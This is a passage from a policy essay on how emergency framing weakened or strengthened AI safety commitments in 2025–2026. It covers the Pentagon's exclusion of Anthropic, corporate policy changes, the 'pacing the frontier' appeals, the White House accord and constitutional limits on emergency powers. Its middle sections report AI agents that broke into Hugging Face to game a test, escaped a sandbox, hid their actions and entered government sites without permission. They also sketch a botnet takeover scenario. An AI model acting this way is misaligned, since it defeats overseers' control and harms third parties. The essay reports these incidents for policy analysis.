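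The emergency power in the 2018 law lets an agency head exclude a supplier first and notify it later, if the agency head finds that "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. The agency must then give the supplier a hearing "as soon as practicable" after dealing with the urgent matter.

### The exclusion of Anthropic

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of endangering American lives and national security. Shortly afterwards, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He still expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while it found a replacement.

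The supporting documents came later. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Anthropic received a letter informing it of the decision, and Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic (2026) states in its appeal brief that it received a copy of the determination only on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

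In March, the California court temporarily blocked the measures. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* reproduces the court's finding that the government had never before applied this label to an American company.

### Two courts and two answers

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misused the 2010 law. That law concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about a contract.

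The government had also skipped the law's safeguards. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was responsible for research and engineering, wrote it instead. In his letters to Congress, Hegseth stated that no milder measure was available but did not discuss any. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

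Michael's memorandum assumed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude in the middle of an operation, a basic mistake that a hearing beforehand might have corrected. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it, so the court saw no reason for the government to act before hearing from the company.

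The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took a different view and on 8 April refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. In its order, it weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict". It did not decide what counts as an urgent national security interest. At the hearing in May, a government lawyer said that the Pentagon had passed over less intrusive measures because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

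On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The majority thought the Pentagon could therefore reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed. They held that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards gave Anthropic a fair process.

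These incidents look less serious in the California judgment's account. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the refusals. In the dispute over the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude when speaking to a contractor, but nobody at the company tried to stop it. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

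The two rulings can both be correct, because the 2018 law covers "any person" and does not require an adversary. Critics still dispute the appeals court's reading. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words point to a narrower set of threats.

The claim of urgency is the weakest part of the Pentagon's case. Officials who feared imminent sabotage would be unlikely to want six more months of service from Anthropic or to tell the company that a deal was close. In partial defense of the Pentagon, replacing software throughout a military takes time, and an immediate ban on new contracts at least stops the dependence from growing. That explains why officials wanted to begin soon, but giving Anthropic a week to respond would have delayed them very little.

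Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that, for now, the Pentagon can continue removing Claude and can bar its use in defence work. The appeals court's ruling does not revive the government-wide ban or the ban on contractors' private dealings, which the California court found unlawful.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

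### What the emergency claim achieved

This is a much stronger case of emergency framing, judged by the five questions, than Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy. Officials cited a danger to soldiers and national security, though not to the country's survival, and used a legal power reserved for urgent cases. They named Anthropic's limits as the obstacle and skipped the notice the company would normally have received.

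It is less clear whom officials had to persuade. Only Anthropic could lift its limits, and it refused. Hegseth could make the designation without anyone's prior approval, so he had to justify it to judges only afterward. One court accepted his claim of urgency and the other rejected it.

The Pentagon had asked for "all lawful uses" months before anyone called Anthropic a security risk, and from January it demanded the same of every AI supplier, so the emergency does not explain why it wanted the limits removed. Hegseth told Amodei that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. The claim of an emergency explains the speed and severity of the government's response, along with its anger at Anthropic's public criticism.

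Anthropic kept its terms after the exclusion, but its refusal may not have changed what the military can do. A government has little need to force one company to abandon its limits if it can buy a similar model elsewhere. Hegseth had pointed out that many other vendors had never raised concerns like Anthropic's, and within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to employees.

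### Limits that OpenAI and Google dropped themselves

OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, when it removed those words from its usage policy. It kept a ban on using its services to harm people or develop weapons. The Intercept, a news site, noticed the change before OpenAI explained it.

OpenAI then said that it wanted broad principles that were easy to remember and apply. It also said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to protect widely used software from cyberattacks. The risk that a ban on everything military could block harmless work would have justified an exception for defensive projects, but OpenAI removed the general ban. By the end of the year it had agreed to work with Anduril, an American weapons company, on defences against drones.

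Google's pledge dated from 2018, when thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025, the same day Google DeepMind made its safety framework depend partly on what other companies did. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and an increasingly complex geopolitical situation. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google replaced the list with a promise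 to use human oversight and respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

This is closer to emergency framing than OpenAI's explanation was, because it presents AI as a contest between political systems. But Hassabis and Manyika did not say that democracies were about to lose the contest, or that the pledge was helping a rival to win it. Their argument might justify working with democratic armies on defence, but it does not explain why Google could no longer rule out surveillance that breaks international norms.

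Commercial interest is enough to explain both changes. OpenAI and Google sell general-purpose technology, governments are large customers, and each company would have lost contracts to rivals by keeping a broad ban. The Pentagon did not have to threaten either company. Its threat against Anthropic showed the risk of refusing, but came a year after Google's decision and two years after OpenAI's.

### The repeal of President Biden's AI order

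Governments can also weaken safety commitments by withdrawing the reviews they impose. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to tell the government about their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. He relied on the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic's limits.

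Biden had created the duty by executive order, without a new law from Congress, so his successor could easily revoke it in the same way. Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he issued an order to remove policies he considered barriers to American dominance in AI.

The repeal of Biden's AI order reduced what the government could learn about dangerous models, but it did not depend on an emergency. The Republican Party had promised it in its 2024 election platform, which said the order hindered innovation and promoted left-wing ideas. Trump's later order mentioned national security alongside economic competitiveness and human flourishing. On the day of the repeal, he formally declared a national emergency over energy to use the powers it gave him, but he needed only his signature to revoke the AI order.

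A defender of the repeal could add that voters had chosen a candidate who openly promised it. That is a good response to the charge that Trump bypassed normal politics, but not to the objection that he removed the reporting duties before replacing them with another review.

### Attempts to bar state AI laws

With the federal duties gone, much of the remaining American AI regulation came from the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. OpenAI had made a similar argument to the White House that spring.

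In this case the speakers named both a rival and the rules that stood in the way, but they failed to persuade the Senate. Senators first softened the proposal by linking it to federal broadband funding, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill. Governors and attorneys general from both parties had opposed it, and many legislators did not want to stop states from protecting children or artists.

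Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed later that year. Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that again described a race with adversaries. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding.

The president's order cannot cancel state laws. The task force still has to convince judges, and only Congress can pass the general ban on state AI laws that supporters wanted. Because the order came after Congress had refused to pass that ban, it looks like a way around the usual procedure. But state laws on frontier AI have continued to take effect, so talk of a race has not been enough to suspend them.

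As with OpenAI's request, companies' wish for a single set of rules would also explain the campaign.

### Europe's delay without an emergency

The European Union has postponed safety duties with much less talk of rivals or war. Its AI Act of 2024 sets the strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026.

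In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It left in place the duties for general-purpose models, which had begun to apply in August 2025.

The Commission justified the delay by pointing out that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. Without them, it said, a small company might spend heavily on the wrong measures. It also presented the delay as part of a wider effort to simplify digital rules and make European companies more competitive. Critics replied that people would be exposed for longer to systems the EU had already judged risky, and that the pressure for delay came from industry and the American government as well as from the missing standards.

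Former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi called slow growth an existential challenge for the EU in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, which influenced the Commission's plans. Yet the Commission did not claim a power to suspend the Act. It had to ask the European Parliament and the member states to amend it, which gave opponents a chance to change or reject the proposal.

### A change of policy or an emergency

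The table applies the five questions to the cases other than the Pentagon dispute.

| Case | Threat to survival or closing window? | Commitment named as an obstacle? | Who had to agree? | Usual procedure skipped? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's military ban, 2024 | No | Partly, as too broad and unclear | OpenAI | None known | Government contracts |
| Google's pledge, 2025 | Rivalry, but no deadline | No | Google | None known | Government contracts and rivals' looser rules |
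| Repeal of Biden's order, 2025 | No | Yes | The president | No | Election promise and change of government |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | A race with China | Yes | Congress, which refused | Partly, through a later executive order | Companies' wish for a single rule |
| EU delay, proposed in 2025 | Mainly competitiveness | Yes | European Parliament and member states | No | Unfinished standards and industry pressure |

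None of these cases meets all five conditions. In most of them, the people who weakened the rule thought it was bad or expensive and had the authority to change it. A new government can reverse its predecessor's policy without an emergency, and calling every reversal a suspension would make the term useless.

One way to tell a suspended rule from an abandoned one is to ask when it will return. A leader who sets a rule aside because of an emergency implies that it is right in normal times, and should be able to say what would end the exception. Trump did not plan to restore the reporting duties Biden had imposed, and Google did not promise to bring back its list of prohibited uses once competition eased. The EU did set new dates, but tied them to the readiness of standards rather than the end of any danger.

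By this standard, even the Pentagon's action was only partly an emergency measure. Hegseth cited urgency to avoid giving notice, but the exclusion he imposed under the 2010 law was permanent, and he declared his decision final. He used a power meant for urgent cases to enforce a lasting policy about who controls military AI.

### Security as a reason for more review

The Trump administration has also cited national security to tighten control over AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department did so when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. By August the White House was planning to vet new models before release, a year and a half after Trump removed the requirement to report safety tests.

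The president was the same throughout this reversal, but the models had changed, which is probably the reason for it. After Mythos proved good at finding software vulnerabilities that spring, officials could see a danger in American models as well as Chinese ones. The government also wanted to use Mythos. The California court notes that White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on the model in April, weeks after calling the company a threat.

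Vetting models before release could restrain developers more than Biden's order did, because his order required them to report results but not to wait for permission. Its effect would depend on whether officials can refuse a release, which dangers they test for and whether they apply the same standard to every company. A government that had just punished one developer for its public statements could also use vetting to favour others.

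## Warnings of imminent danger used to ask for restraint in 2026

Like officials, employees and chief executives of the leading AI companies cited danger as a reason for tighter control. In the summer and autumn of 2026, they warned that their own technology might soon get out of hand and asked for slower development. The companies then made several new safety promises, which suggests that emergency framing can support safety commitments as well as weaken them. None of the new promises carried a penalty for breaking it.

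### The employees' statement

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about automating AI research. They thought the companies might be close to doing this, and saw a real risk that models would then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. They thought competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. In a personal comment, Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the necessary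 mechanisms before the government got involved.

Executives often cite rivals to explain why they cannot keep a promise, but the signers cited them to explain why they needed a rule for everyone. Firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model would have reason to do the same.

The warning gained a concrete example that summer, when a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, adds that the agents organised themselves to leave a contained environment and hid what they were doing.

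People who called for "pacing" meant different things by it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, defines it more loosely, comparing a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine. A company that kept improving its models at the current speed would satisfy Eth's definition but might have to wait at a threshold under the first.

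### Amodei's essay and its limit

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) made a more urgent appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had been speeding up AI research since roughly the summer and the Hugging Face breach showed what misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

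He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the idea first attracted wide attention. The models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. They have plenty to study in current models. He believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure.

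The essay fits the pattern that securitization theorists describe. As the way out, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
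3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed unilaterally only to having the evaluators, who can reveal whether a company keeps a promise to slow down but do not themselves slow it. The limits on speed were to come later and depended on other companies and governments.

Rivals responded within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, whose SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which Altman also promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Neither Musk nor Hassabis made a specific promise in the replies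 Berkowitz quotes.

Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down by no more than their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead and endanger national security. This limit is a competitor clause applied to a whole country. It also matches the 2013 race model's result for the most hostile rivalry, in which the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

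This is in tension with Amodei's hope for an extra year or two. Unless the American lead is at least that long, the extra time depends on China's cooperation. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the agreements he had in mind. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared the idea to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

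David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suspected another motive. That night he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by an industry to shape regulation for its own benefit. His challenge is a useful test because outsiders can check at least part of what the companies did next.

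### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from accessing computer systems in unintended ways
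- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord creates no legal duty and sets no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The signers left open the possibility of making the measures law later.

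Amodei had asked for limits on speed, but the accord contains none. He called it only "a start", while Sacks was satisfied that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Roe divides securitization into two stages, identification and mobilization. The warnings did well at identification, since the heads of rival companies and the president all acknowledged a problem, but poorly at mobilization, since the government accepted a promise of better supervision when it could have required a slower pace. Gan's model suggests that labs would use much of the extra protection from better supervision to move faster.

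At first the accord had no dates either. On 3 December the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

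The dates improve on the White House pledges of 2023 because anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor by December 31. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and each company hires its own. Some companies may also be uneasy about the government task force that negotiated the deadlines, because one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, wrote the memorandum that the Pentagon used to exclude Anthropic.

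### Pauses and releases

OpenAI's restraint began before Amodei's essay and followed its own security failures. After the pause that Altman described in July, an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company was slowing releases as well as development. Yet it released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, in early September.

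OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive for a pause. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that at a staff meeting, Altman raised the idea of pausing jointly with rivals. At about the same time, heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power has a commercial reason to train less, because that frees chips to serve customers.

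The best-documented pause came in late September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. The company stopped training its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

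On 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had announced the pause, its condition for ending it and the safeguards it had added. This closely resembled an if-then commitment, but OpenAI made it after the danger appeared and decided for itself that it had met the condition.

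The table sets these steps beside the companies' releases. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded the Google and OpenAI models in its rankings.

| Date in 2026 | Restraint | Release or resumption |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses frontier training | |
| Early September | | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training again and holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 23 October | | OpenAI says it has resumed training |
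| 28 October | | Google offers Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users |
| 9 November | | Anthropic introduces Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Mid-November | | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 18 November | | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks |
| 30 November | Anthropic discloses that it has paused general release of new advanced models and delayed training | |

These releases did not break any promise. Amodei had written that pacing means taking adequate time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, and that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. This promise is hard to break because nobody has defined adequate time or knows how fast the companies would have moved without it. METR's October assessment of Anthropic found its models improving about twice as fast as before, which gives no sign of a slowdown in the weeks after the essay.

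OpenAI did reasonably well by Sacks's test, since it paused within two weeks of his challenge without waiting for a law. Anthropic took eleven weeks to announce a comparable step. But the timing of OpenAI's pauses suggests that accidents restrained the company more than warnings did. Altman attributed the July pause to the breach, and two of the three pauses came before the September essay. The essay's clearest results were the promises to admit evaluators.

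### The proposals of 30 November

OpenAI and Amodei each published a further proposal on 30 November. OpenAI called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company wanted shared rules so that cautious developers would not fall behind. OpenAI also wrote that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

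OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is, on average, when it predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity is better. A common measure would make limits easier to compare between companies. But a developer may be able to make a model much better at breaking into computers, for example by giving it practice, without making it better at predicting text in general.

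Constantin pointed out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, concluded that OpenAI had found "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

In his second essay, Amodei again rejected a general pause, arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He now wanted legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and he described the company's latest measures as first steps towards following these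 principles voluntarily, which it hoped to formalise over time.

Amodei also used urgency to defend state laws, whose opponents had invoked the race with China. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that because the situation is urgent, federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. He also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Both positions count against Sacks's charge, because a company that wanted regulation only for its own convenience would more likely ask for a single national rule and protection from lawsuits.

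### Critics on both sides

A speed limit could still favour Anthropic, because a rule that slows every company equally tends to preserve their ranking. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf also objects to letting the industry police itself, which is roughly what the White House agreed to twelve days later.

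Critics had already doubted Anthropic's sincerity. Earlier in 2026 the company had suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the suggestion was a genuine call to slow down.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the company's decision in February to drop its pause commitment. By 24 November the centre had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signers included both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI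 to develop faster. Both groups could agree because the statement accused Anthropic of inconsistency, which the company could resolve either by slowing down or by giving up its warnings.

Mowshowitz objects more specifically to Amodei's argument that Anthropic leads a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. Amodei concedes that staying ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate for superintelligence, so he thinks copying them does not make up for the acceleration.

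Chinese commentators saw the appeal as an attempt to protect American companies. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), published by the Chinese Communist Party newspaper Global Times, contrasts Amodei's words with Anthropic's spending. The company had agreed to buy more than $180 billion of computing power from three suppliers and was also paying Musk's SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month. Amodei's essay appeared the day after Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to raise $100 billion by selling shares. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies could afford audits and safety tests more easily than new ones.

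The spending shows that Anthropic expected to keep growing. The contracts alone do not show how fast it planned to develop more capable models, because a company also needs computing power to serve customers and study safety. Legislators can also spare small firms, as California did when it reserved the strictest duties of SB 53 for developers with large revenues.

The newspaper has an interest in the dispute, since Amodei also supported controls on chip exports to China. Even so, its reaction shows a problem with his plan, because the warning that might persuade Washington to act could make Beijing less willing to join. Amodei asked for China's cooperation but wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger". Two days later a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman answered that "fear-mongering" and confrontation would hamper global governance of AI. The warning did not prevent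 all cooperation, as the White House agreed later that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Emergency powers in the service of safety

Senator Bernie Sanders asked for much more than the companies did. In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists. In early December, according to Newsweek, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a pause and a ban. Berkowitz suggests that company leaders may have supported a slowdown partly to avoid such restrictions.

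Despite his language, Sanders was using the ordinary legislative process. A bill needs majorities in both houses of Congress, and opponents can question its definitions, propose amendments or defeat it. By contrast, a president who formally declared an emergency over AI could gain powers without a new vote in Congress, as Trump did with his 2025 energy declaration. Using such powers to order a stop to AI training might protect the public, but it would bypass the debate over which systems are dangerous, who decides and when the pause ends. The Commerce Department's June order to suspend Fable 5 had some of these features.

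The best argument for acting this way is that time is short. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The EU took about three years to pass its proposed AI Act, while Amodei expected a grave danger within a year. A mistaken pause may also seem easier to correct than a catastrophe. But delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

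Some calls for restraint already involve an exception to an ordinary rule. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less, and an agreement among AI companies to slow down could resemble that. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an antitrust exemption. If companies do need one, Congress could grant it openly, for a fixed period and only for safety agreements. A blanket waiver in the name of urgency would also let companies coordinate on prices or shut out new competitors.

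Under Floyd's last-resort test, a president would have no duty to impose a pause by emergency order until milder measures had failed. The White House accord is one such measure, and its first deadlines fall on 31 December. If companies miss them, or if their auditors find serious faults that nobody fixes, the case for compulsion will be stronger. Congress could also pass a law on the same evidence.

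## How constitutions limit emergency powers and whether the limits hold

A president who stopped AI training by emergency order would use a kind of power that states have tried to limit for more than two thousand years. Lawmakers have tried several ways to let a government act fast in a crisis and ensure that it returns to the ordinary rules afterwards, with mixed results.

### How the main limits work

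The Roman Republic separated the people who declared an emergency from the person who gained power by it. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the two consuls, who headed the government, to appoint a dictator with sweeping military and police powers. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had good reason to resist unless the danger was serious. The dictator served for at most six months, could not renew his term and depended on the Senate for money. About ninety dictators served under these limits over three centuries, and none overstayed. But Sulla revived the office in 82 BC without a time limit, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both had armies loyal to them personally.

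Under Article 16 of the French constitution, the president decides whether a threat is grave enough and how long the emergency lasts. Charles de Gaulle used the article in April 1961 against a military revolt in Algeria. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept his emergency powers for months.

A time limit does little if renewal is easy. Israel has been in a state of emergency since its creation in 1948. Its present basic law limits an emergency to a year, but parliament can renew it by a simple majority as often as it likes. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which presidents routinely do. *Manufactured Emergencies*, published in the Yale Law Journal in 2020, points out that the country had been under at least one state of emergency for forty years. When Congress voted in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican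 border, he vetoed the resolution.

Some constitutions protect certain rights and institutions even in an emergency. The Nazis had exploited the emergency powers in Germany's previous constitution, so the present one allows only narrow exceptions to its usual rules. Even if the country is attacked, the government may hold people for no more than four days without a judge's decision, and it may not impair the work of the constitutional court. South Africa's constitution lists rights that the government must respect in any emergency.

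Courts can also reject an emergency claim, but often too late. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the forced removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, a judgment that hardly any lawyer now defends. President Ford formally rescinded the order behind the removal in 1976, and Congress compensated the survivors in 1988.

### Ackerman's ladder of majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a stricter kind of time limit in 2004, with terrorism in mind. He thought an attack might kill hundreds of thousands of people but would not replace the government. He saw a greater long-term danger in politicians taking away liberties to reassure a frightened public and never restoring them.

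In his version for the magazine The American Prospect, the president may act alone for only a week or two while Congress considers the matter. The powers then lapse unless a majority of both houses votes to continue them for two months. Each further extension also lasts two months, and the required majority rises to 60, 70 and finally 80 percent. The table shows how this would work for an emergency beginning on 1 January, with percentages based on all members of each house.

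| Period | Share needed | House votes (of 435) | Senate votes (of 100) | Senators who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 January | None | – | – | – |
| 15 January–14 March | Majority | 218 | 51 | 50 |
| 15 March–14 May | 60% | 261 | 60 | 41 |
| 15 May–14 July | 70% | 305 | 70 | 31 |
| From 15 July, every two months | 80% | 348 | 80 | 21 |

By mid-July, 21 senators could end an emergency that the other 79 wanted to keep. A president who wanted the powers for a whole year would have to win six separate votes in each house, three of them with at least 80 percent. The president also could not let the emergency lapse and declare a new one the next day, because the majority needed for a new emergency would fall only as gradually as it had risen.

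Ackerman expected the rising vote thresholds for renewing an emergency to change behaviour well before the highest one applied. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers sparingly. Legislators who are afraid to vote against the president just after an attack can support the emergency twice and then oppose another renewal. To judge the case for renewal, they also need information that the government may prefer to hide. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees and immediate access to the government's documents.

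He had "no stake" in the exact numbers, and he admitted that officials might start using a ready-made emergency procedure for middling crises. Other critics rejected more than the details. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, thinks the proposal overlooks morality. The ladder would limit how long the state could detain people without the usual evidence, but detaining an innocent person is wrong from the first day, however many legislators have approved it. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, distrust the whole idea of setting aside the ordinary constitution in an emergency.

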